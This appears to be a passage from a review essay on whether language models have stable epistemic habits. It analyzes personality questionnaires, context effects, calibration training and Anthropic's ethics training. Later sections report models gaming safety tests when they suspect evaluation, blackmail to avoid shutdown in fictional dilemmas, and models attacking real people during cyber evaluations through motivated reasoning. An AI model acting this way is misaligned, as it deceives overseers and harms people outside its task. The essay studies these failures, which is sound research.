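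Over many items, a respondent's average answer is therefore *θ* + *b* on forward items and 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on reversed ones. A stronger trait raises one average and lowers the other, while a stronger bias raises both. So if respondents differ mainly in the trait, the two averages will correlate negatively, and if they differ mainly in bias, positively. Among people, the correlation was between −.69 and −.82 for the five personality traits. Among models, it was between .61 and .81. If *ρ* is this correlation, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

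$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2},$$

which gives 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but without them the range would still be about 78–87%.

The usual checks on a questionnaire would have missed this problem. On scales with few or no reversed items, models' answers had reliabilities of .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. On balanced scales, the answers to different items hardly agreed. Across 29 scales and tasks, the proportion of reversed items correlated −.95 with how well the items agreed, compared with −.41 among people. Choice tasks had the same weakness. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that favors the letter B will appear to prefer risk.

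More capable models showed less bias. On an index of the average size of the bias across scales, the proprietary models scored 0.23 and the others 0.48, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the other 46 models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the correlations with size (−.14 to −.25) were not statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation must reach about −.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

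The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, so it can't rule out a trait they all share. If every model were equally open-minded, open-mindedness would explain none of the variation between them. But the models' scores on the personality traits clustered near the midpoint, so these data provide no evidence of a strong shared trait either.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff leave open whether models lack dispositions or the questionnaires are unsuitable for them. For example, an item about enjoying parties makes little sense for a model, which has never attended one. The second explanation is weaker for AOT items, since it makes sense to ask a model whether people should consider evidence against their opinions. But the study did not include an AOT scale.

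Response bias is itself a regular tendency that models show without being asked. It was fairly stable within a model across similar questionnaires, but less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks. Some models favored high answers and others low ones, so the bias isn't simply an eagerness to agree that comes from post-training. But it fails the first criterion, because favoring high or low answers is not a way of handling evidence.

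### A model that answers 5 to everything

Suppose a model answers 5 to every item on an AOT scale that runs from 1 to 6. Its answers would indicate equal agreement that people should consider evidence against their opinions and that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness.

To score a reversed item, researchers subtract the answer from 7. The model therefore scores 5 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal weight on each kind, its estimated trait is

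$$\frac{5 + 2}{2} = 3.5,$$

the midpoint of the scale. Its response bias is the average of its raw answers minus the midpoint, or 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. The 3.5 doesn't mean that the model is moderately open-minded. Its answers never depended on what the items said, so they contain no information about open-mindedness.

A plain average would hide this unless the scale had equal numbers of forward and reversed items. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) lists a short AOT scale with two forward items and four reversed ones. On a six-point version, the model that always answers 5 would score (2 × 5 + 4 × 2)/6 = 3.0. A model that always answers 2 would score (2 × 2 + 4 × 5)/6 = 4.0 and look more open-minded. With four forward items and two reversed ones, the first model would score 4.0 and the second 3.0.

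A balanced scale removes this problem, but others remain. Suppose a third model answers 6 to every forward item and 1 to every reversed one, so its estimated trait is 6 and its response bias is zero. Like Carla, it may still endorse the norm without following it. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that models shift toward socially desirable answers once they infer that someone is testing their personality. In the response model, such a shift counts as trait rather than bias, so reversed items can't detect it.

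### Reliable scores from prompted characters

The best-known evidence for questionnaires seems to contradict this. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models and found that some gave reliable and valid personality scores. They gave the models the same 300-item questionnaire that Meyer, Garcia and Wulff used, a 44-item questionnaire, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

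Each model received 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short self-descriptions with different wordings of the instructions. One description mentioned a love of mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter. Each prompt counted as one respondent. In the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. In models without post-training, the correlation was close to zero.

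Response bias is unlikely to explain the .90, because both kinds of item were about equally common on the long questionnaire, so a constant bias would largely cancel out. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff compared different models in their default state, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared characters played by the same model. Their result is good evidence that a capable model can answer two questionnaires as the same imaginary person would, but a trait measured this way belongs to the model together with its prompt.

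Playing a character consistently is also a capability. The personality scores became more reliable and valid with post-training and, among post-trained models, usually with size. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the scores improved for the same reasons that such models are better at following instructions and understanding language. A personality score that depends so much on capability does not easily meet the fourth criterion.

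To study behavior as well, the researchers instructed four models to show each trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and had them write social media posts. A separate program's ratings of the personality in the posts correlated .67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in studies of people. But the same instructions shaped both the answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely extraverted will probably tick "talkative" and write about parties, so the correlation doesn't show what it would do without the instruction.

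### Self-reports and behavior

A fairer test of whether questionnaire answers predict behavior uses behavior that the prompt doesn't describe. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 post-trained models with their behavior in tasks on risk, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people suggests, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed their sycophancy.

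Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, so this test may have been too hard. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward the specific behavior in each task. They varied the settings and prompts 54 ways and calculated correlations within each model. The table shows how well self-reports predicted behavior within the same conversation and across separate ones. The last column shows how closely a model's behavior matched between the two kinds of conversation.

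| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within a single conversation, specific questions predicted a model's behavior about as well as they predict people's, while broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. But the questions influenced the behavior. A model that had just evaluated a policy, such as avoiding losses, tended to adopt it. For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared once the questions were no longer in the context. The self-reports were fairly consistent between conversations (.59), but the behavior was not.

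On implicit bias, by contrast, the models' behavior was almost perfectly consistent, but a model gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes. A model can therefore have a stable tendency that is the opposite of the one it reports.

The honesty task is closest to a thinking disposition, because AOT requires confidence to fit the evidence. The correlation between self-reports and behavior on this task fell only from .67 to .53 when the two were measured in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this result as provisional because the task's design prevented one of their checks, and they note that only a few models account for the correlations that remained. Across all four tasks, self-reports still predicted behavior in separate conversations for only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. Giving the models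 characters to play made their self-reports more consistent but did not make them predict behavior for any of the other nine.

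## How far models' epistemic behavior changes with context

A model's description of itself can differ greatly from how others judge its behavior. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to rate their own kindness. They also had the models judge one another's replies to questions from a Reddit forum, without knowing which model wrote each reply. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but ranked sixth in the judging, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score and ranked third.

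Behavior is therefore better evidence than self-description, but it may change with the setting. The largest studies of such changes show how large the effects can be and what form they take, but they mainly measure values or personality, and only a few of their results concern epistemic behavior.

### Personas and types of question

Chang and colleagues gave each of five models five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 model-persona combinations judged one another's replies against a written set of values. Persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and model for 21%. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

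The 79% depends heavily on the choice of personas. It would have been lower with five similar personas and higher with sharply contrasting ones. The effect of a persona also depends on what the study measures. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told eight models "You are a philosopher" or "You are an AI agent", the models' scores on four basic beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe, did not change. Answers to a broader survey of worldviews changed more, especially when the prompt described a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

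Most users don't assign a persona, so it is more useful to know whether a model behaves similarly across different types of questions. Chang and colleagues scored five models' kindness on Reddit questions, on opening messages that volunteers had written to AI assistants, and on moral dilemmas written by a model. Their published scores imply correlations of .44 to .76 between these sets, higher than the .2 or .3 typical of people's behavior in different situations. But five models is a very small sample, and each score averages many replies, so it is much more stable than a single observation of a person.

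### Essays, news articles and vlogs

In an exploratory part of *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote about 100 topics in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral version. Automatic classifiers scored the 22,500 texts on six emotions and five personality traits, and the researchers ranked the models on each trait in each context.

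They measured how well the five rankings agreed with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. The average across the 11 traits was .66. This sounds higher than it is, because five unrelated rankings would still give about .2. With *m* rankings, the average correlation between two of them is

$$\frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{5 \times .66 - 1}{4} \approx .58.$$

On average, 40% of the variance in scores came from differences between models, 40% from differences between contexts, and 20% from the interaction of the two, meaning that the same context affects models differently. Only this interaction can change how the models rank from one context to another.

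The median text score differed by only 0.3 percentage points from that of a reference text on the same topic. Trhlik and colleagues attribute the changing ranks to noise rather than to large differences in how models behave across contexts.

Their main experiment found larger effects. Five models repeatedly chose between two countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy, in the same five contexts. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The figure was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B alone, compared with 10% when they reworded its prompts and 5% when they changed how random its output was.

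### Facts, hedges and early verdicts

Four of the six questions are matters of taste, but which country has the higher life expectancy is a matter of fact, so the answer shouldn't depend on whether someone is writing a vlog. Context still changed the models' choices on this question in 16 of 50 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for six of these and Qwen3 for none. The changes were probably small. On life expectancy and democracy together, the average gap in rank between countries of the Global North and Global South varied by only 0.4 places across contexts, compared with 1.9 places on matters of taste.

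Trhlik and colleagues also analyzed the reasoning the models wrote before choosing. Hedges such as "perhaps" and "might" were most common in the neutral context. In the news context, the first words announcing a winner came 50% to 61% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 61% to 79% in the other contexts.

A model that states its verdict earlier may have considered less evidence, or it may only be following the format, since news articles usually put the conclusion near the top. The verdict's position in the text doesn't show when the model settled on it. When Llama 3.3 70B had to choose without writing any reasoning, context affected its choices in 41 of 60 comparisons, compared with 22 when it wrote its reasoning first. Early verdicts in the written reasoning therefore can't be the main source of the context effect. Hedging is even weaker evidence of an epistemic difference, because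 a model can add "perhaps" without being less confident.

### Divorce, unemployment and agent systems

In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, which are programs that organize a model's work on a task. Before answering, each had to imagine being in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or having gone through one of six life events, such as marriage or job loss. The questionnaire measures self-reported personality, and the prompt told the models to take the situation into account, so a model that reports more anxiety after an imaginary divorce may just be describing how a divorced person would feel.

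GPT-4o-mini provides the most informative comparison because both agent systems, CAMEL and AutoGen, ran on it. When the model was tested on its own in different places, its conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. The score fell by about 4 to 6 points in CAMEL, and by nearly 20 in several places in AutoGen. The weights were the same, so the instructions and structure around the model must have produced the difference. Finding out how a product handles evidence therefore requires testing the whole product.

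Other results from *PTCBench* are hard to use. Its text reports that divorce lowered Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness by more than 12 points, but a table gives divorce the smallest average effect of any event on Claude. The study also tested whether these contexts changed the accuracy of a model's reasoning, which is closer to epistemic behavior than personality traits are. The detailed results link divorce and unemployment to worse reasoning, but the highlighted conclusion is that these events tend to improve it.

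### True statements that models stop accepting

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models with publicly available weights whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after putting 100 other statements in front of the question. Some came from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others were about invented things, such as a city of Norminsk in a place called Jamoates.

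Dies and colleagues measured the retraction rate, the share of true statements a model had accepted at first but no longer called true. For cities, the median rate across models was 51% to 53% after invented statements and 17% to 27% after fictional ones. For word meanings, it was 49% to 67% after invented statements and 29% to 34% after fictional ones. Contexts with only 20 or 50 statements gave similar results.

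These rates are high, but they may not measure changes of belief. Two of the three possible answers count as a retraction, so a model that answered at random would retract 67% of the statements it had accepted. A hundred sentences about places that don't exist might also make a model more likely to answer "neither true nor false" to anything that follows. That would be a response bias, but it would still harm users who ask about real places such as Surat.

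However, the retractions often involved obscure or ambiguous statements, such as one that places Lima in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio). A model that retracts such statements more readily than plain ones is at least responding to a real difference in how doubtful the statements are.

Dies and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognize true statements from a model's internal activity. When they retrained it with the fictional or invented statements labeled as true, it missed fewer than 8% of the true statements it had recognized before. But the classifier used internal activity from each statement alone, without the 100 others in front of it, so this part of the study can't show whether the models still represented the truth internally when they changed their answers.

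### Longer conversations

Every message in a conversation adds to a model's context. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite research in which models departed from their system prompts within a few rounds of dialogue, and other research in which models' stated beliefs changed after long discussions or reading. In their own experiment, two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages before answering questions about their worldview, and the conversations consistently changed the answers.

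Changing a belief after reading a text can be reasonable, since the text may contain evidence. Evidence is a less likely explanation when two copies of one model change their beliefs while talking to each other, because they have the same training and no outside source of information. They could still work out something that neither would have produced in a single answer. But people's attitudes can become more extreme just from thinking about an issue, and a long exchange between copies may have a similar effect. The surveys measured only stated beliefs, so it's unclear whether the models also became worse at weighing new evidence.

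### Pushback without new evidence

A model is sycophantic if it abandons a correct answer when a user replies "I think that's wrong" without giving a reason. But ignoring every objection isn't ideal either, because users may object more often when an answer is wrong.

Say that a model is 90% sure of its answer, and that users object to 10% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is correct is

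$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 64\%.$$

When a user objects to its answer, the model should become less confident and perhaps check its work, but it should keep the answer unless the check turns up an error. If the same user repeats the objection more forcefully, the model gets almost no new information.

The total number of answers a model changes under pressure is a poor measure of its epistemic behavior. A better measure compares how often the model abandons correct answers with how often it abandons wrong ones. A model that abandons 40% of each is responding only to the pressure, while one that abandons 5% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones is rechecking its answers when challenged.

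Dies and colleagues cite earlier research that found sycophancy and inconsistent answers over several turns of conversation. Such behavior may also be hard to predict. In Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy test, the prompts and settings that made a model more sycophantic in one kind of conversation did not do so in another.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may perform closer to its maximum than to its typical level. It may also behave in whatever way it expects the test to reward, even if that is not its best performance.

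Current models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Chinese models rarely showed such awareness until recently, but *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months they had nearly caught up with American models.

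A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

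In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same information, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, picked because it seemed likely to show a difference, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

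Models can also do worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in real use. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance, and naming the wrong objective worsened its performance. This may explain why peralice's line, which mentioned agent behavior as well as a benchmark, had such a large effect on Fable 5.2.

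These experiments concern cheating and safety, but the same problem would affect a test of open-mindedness. Suppose a model uses contrary evidence 90% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time otherwise. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will score

$$0.96 \times 90\% + 0.04 \times 40\% = 88\%.$$

Users whose requests never make the model suspect a test will get the 40% rate. Researchers could look only at the tests the model didn't suspect, but only about 20 of the 500 would qualify, so the estimate of that rate would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

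A model can reason badly about whether it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Like Ben with the conjunction rule, it often didn't act on the right answer it could give when asked. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

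### Broken dispositions and if–then patterns

A model can have a thinking disposition and still behave differently across contexts, because a fixed rule can produce varied behavior. A model that checks ten sources about a cancer treatment and one about a laptop may be applying Baron's rule for when to stop searching in both cases. Variation is a problem when it has nothing to do with the evidence or the stakes, such as when a model gives a different answer about life expectancy because the context is a vlog.

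Even unwelcome variation may follow a regular if–then pattern, as some people's behavior does. The country choices give some support for this, since all five models favored the Global South more than usual in the vlog context and the Global North more than usual in the neutral one. But a shift that all models share reflects the context, just as nearly everyone is quieter in a library. To describe one model's profile, researchers need to show that models respond differently to the same contexts and that these differences recur on new tasks. The 20% interaction in the essay study is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from tiny differences in emotion and personality.

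Researchers could test whether models' weak spots are stable by planting contrary evidence in medical, legal and programming tasks, recording how often each model uses it, and repeating the test with new tasks of each kind. If one model neglected the evidence mainly in legal tasks both times, and another mainly in programming, users could plan around those weaknesses. If the weak spots changed between tests, as the sycophancy results suggest they might, users could rely on nothing more specific than each model's average.

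A pattern of behavior can be regular without being a good disposition. If a model considered contrary evidence when, and only when, it suspected a test, anyone who knew this could predict its behavior well. Its weights would contain a real disposition, but only to consider contrary evidence when someone seems to be checking.

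## Whether post-training instills epistemic habits that generalize

Developers want a model to have epistemic habits, which are ways of handling evidence and uncertainty that appear across different tasks and contexts without anyone requesting them. A model that has learned to consider contrary evidence only when a prompt looks like a test does not have such a habit. Post-training is the obvious place to instill these habits, but it can also teach only a style, such as hedging phrases unrelated to how doubtful an answer is.

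### How post-training teaches habits and styles

The simplest post-training method is imitation, which trains a model to make the words of example answers more likely. Suppose the person writing the examples knows a lot about bridges and little about beetles, so the bridge answers sound confident and the beetle answers begin with "I'm not certain, but". A model trained on these examples will hedge about beetles too, even if it learned more about beetles than about bridges in pre-training. Its hedges follow the writer's knowledge, so readers can't use them to judge what the model knows.

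Developers also reward answers that people rate highly. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict them. This method reinforces whatever raters notice and like. If a user's business plan has an error deep in a spreadsheet, a rater who never opens the spreadsheet may prefer the answer that praises the plan. Over many such comparisons, the model becomes more agreeable, which people can easily mistake for open-mindedness.

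The wrong habit may then spread to new situations. In an exercise on finding hidden defects, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do what its reward model would score highly, and the model learned 52 such behaviors. Investigators received one of the 52 and had to work out the cause they all shared.

Flattery doesn't raise a model's reward when its answers can be checked, as with 47 × 86 = 4,042. But the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including admitting ignorance. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a model that is only 10% sure has a higher expected reward if it guesses than if it says it doesn't know.

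Developers can also train a model on documents that describe a character, such as articles and stories about an AI that admits its mistakes. Because this teaches the model to predict such documents, the model may learn to describe a careful assistant without becoming one, much as Carla can describe open-mindedness.

Documents can also change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about their specification (the developer's statement of how a model should behave) and then on examples. Two models that received identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. This makes sense because the same example can fit different motives. An assistant that declines to recommend a stock could be modest about its knowledge or worried about lawsuits, and these motives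 would lead to different behavior on a topic with no legal risk, such as beetles.

### A test for empty hedging

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and hedge on 30 of their answers, but differ only in which answers they hedge on.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 30 hedged answers | 21 (70%) | 12 (40%) |
| Correct among the 70 other answers | 49 (70%) | 58 (83%) |
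| Errors found by checking only the hedged answers | 9 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Model A's hedged answers are no more likely to be wrong than its other answers, so its hedging is only a style. Model B's hedges indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong. A user with time to check only 30 answers would find twice as many errors by checking B's hedged answers as by checking A's, even though the two models are equally accurate and sound equally cautious.

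Researchers often summarize this kind of information with a figure called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the model was more confident in the correct one, with ties counting half. A score of .5 means that confidence carries no information, and 1 is perfect. When a model either hedges or doesn't, the AUROC is the average of two proportions: the share of correct answers without a hedge and the share of wrong answers with one. For model B this is

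$$\frac{58/70 + 18/30}{2} \approx .71,$$

and for model A it is exactly .5.

The test needs enough questions, because with 100, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points between hedged and unhedged answers. Researchers should also repeat it with differently worded prompts, because Lin cites studies in which trivial edits, such as extra spaces, changed models' accuracy by as much as 76 points.

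A model can still pass for a poor reason. Suppose model B hedged on every medical question and on nothing else, and medicine happened to be its weakest subject. Its hedges would be informative on this set of questions but useless on a set where the medical questions were easy. Lin describes a stricter standard from measurement theory, under which a score measures an attribute only if changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. By that standard, removing evidence the model needs should make it hedge more on the same question.

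### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this idea into training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it.

One version earned a reward only for correct answers. Another had to state its confidence as well, and earned

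$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability, *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.36 if it says so and 0.20 if it claims certainty. With the usual reward, it could expect 0.60 whatever confidence it stated.

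The logarithmic penalty for bad confidence estimates is a standard way to score forecasts, but here it would reward deliberate errors. A model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and honestly stated 50% confidence, would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better by giving a nonsensical answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues tested the models on their training task and on six others covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, the Brier score is half the score used for the forecasters, so it runs from 0 (best) to 1. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

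| Tested on | Rewarded for | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | Nothing (original model) | 39.7% | .53 | .54 | .53 |
| Training task | Correctness | 63.0% | .37 | .50 | .37 |
| Training task | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | .21 | .69 | .03 |
| Six other tasks | Nothing (original model) | 53.3% | .41 | .54 | .40 |
| Six other tasks | Correctness | 53.9% | .46 | .50 | .46 |
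| Six other tasks | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | .21 | .68 | .21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness must have stated near certainty for almost every answer. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a Brier score and a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, and an AUROC of .50. The trained model's figures match this pattern on the training task (37% wrong) and on the others (46% wrong). The original model was already badly overconfident, and this training removed what little doubt it expressed, even on tasks outside the training.

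The other model's habit transferred only in part. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on new tasks as on the old one (AUROC of .68 against .69). But its calibration error rose from .03 to .21, so its confidence became a much poorer guide to how often it was right. Its Brier score of .21 on the new tasks was only modestly better than the .25 a model would get by always saying "50%". The model rewarded only for correctness scored far worse, though, and the new reward barely reduced accuracy.

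Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge how likely the first model's answers were to be correct. On the training task, it was nearly as good as the first model at telling right answers from wrong ones (.66), but its score fell to .58 on the other tasks. The researchers suggest that a model may judge its own answers better because it can reason about its doubts and use the same internal information that produced the answer, though their experiment did not isolate either cause.

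Imitation also improved calibration. In a version for mathematics, the model was first trained on 500 examples in which a stronger model analyzed the uncertainty of a solution. It became the best calibrated of all, but its accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped sharply.

Several newer methods show similar transfer. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On questions about science and trivia, they were better calibrated than models that stated it only once, though errors remained. When the smaller model's answer was correct, its confidence was about 5 percentage points higher after reasoning than before. This is belief updating in a narrow sense, because the model could update only on its own reasoning.

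In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reporting an uncertainty score based on how much their answers varied between attempts. The improvement carried over to unseen tasks, and the researchers conclude that the models had learned a robust way of reasoning about uncertainty. This conclusion may be too strong, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will be scored as certain.

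Another approach takes less work: it leaves the model unchanged and rescales its stated confidence by a fixed rule, which researchers fit to questions with known answers. According to *BaseCal* (2026), this fails when accuracy differs between sets of questions. Because the same rule applies to every question, it helps only where the model is wrong about as often as it was on the questions used to fit the rule. *BaseCal* instead corrects a post-trained model's confidence with signals from the same model before post-training, and this worked better on new questions. If the earlier model is useful for this, post-training has probably weakened the model's ability to express its doubts.

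All of these methods involve prompting the model for a confidence estimate or computing one for it. Their results are good evidence that training can make a requested estimate more informative on unfamiliar questions. A model with an epistemic habit should also disclose problems without being asked. For example, if one of the eight paragraphs is missing, it should mention the gap even when the user asks only for the answer.

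### Training Claude to give advice

The best evidence of transfer to very different situations concerns ethics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some of Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads in company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. In the others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

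Most of the experiments further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on written examples. Some examples put the AI in dilemmas much like those in the test. Others were ordinary chats in which a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a good purpose, and the AI gave advice. The table shows how often each version of the model then misbehaved, averaged across the three kinds of test.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
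|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas and explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI gives a user carefully revised advice | 3 million | 1% or less |
| AI gives a user advice, without the final revision | | 19% |

Training on examples of good behavior had surprisingly little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the behavior worked much better. Chats in which the AI gave advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although the AI made no decision of its own and used no tools in those chats.

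The final revision mattered most. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document from Anthropic that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the advice was nearly useless as training material. The unrevised chats concerned the same dilemmas, so the subject matter can't explain why the revised ones worked better.

When Kutasov and colleagues picked examples using ratings from the preference model Anthropic used at the time, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this model was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such a situation.

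A model could still do well on the dilemmas by learning the test, so Kutasov and colleagues ran a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. Training on similar dilemmas had nearly eliminated misbehavior in the test but had not reduced it in such audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

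In another series of experiments, training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. To check that the models had not merely memorized the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues compared how well each model recalled it with how that model behaved, and found a strong correlation. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, so more text could have improved recall and behavior separately.

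One possible explanation is that the advice taught the models to recognize ethics tests. Their pre-training ended before Anthropic published these particular dilemmas, so they could not have learned them there. But the advice could still have made them more likely to treat a story about an engineer's affair as a test. The audit makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the models may have recognized the audit as a test too.

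### Good conduct and good judgment

None of these results shows that Claude handles evidence better, because the tests measured whether it blackmailed, sabotaged or framed someone. After the advice training, the model reasoned more thoroughly about the blackmail dilemma, considering five options and the consequences of each, which closely resembles open-minded search. But a model could refuse to blackmail anyone and still be completely certain of wrong answers to factual questions.

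Later events suggest that training can improve a model's behavior without making it handle evidence well. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onward and reported large improvements in behavior. Yet in the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two failings of the models. The first was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second was motivated reasoning, which is reasoning toward a convenient conclusion, such as that the people under attack are not real. This is a failure to handle evidence well, and it resembles myside bias, except that the conclusion served the model's task rather than a conviction.

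The incidents show that teaching a model ethical reasoning does not by itself ensure good epistemic habits. They are not a controlled comparison, though, and there might have been more of them without the training.

Training against sycophancy and deception comes closer to targeting an epistemic outcome. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train away ten failings, including these two, one at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on public tests without damaging its general ability. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

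This is encouraging, particularly the result over several turns, because sycophancy often appears only when a user persists. But agreeing with users less is an epistemic improvement only if the model still changes its answer when a user is right.

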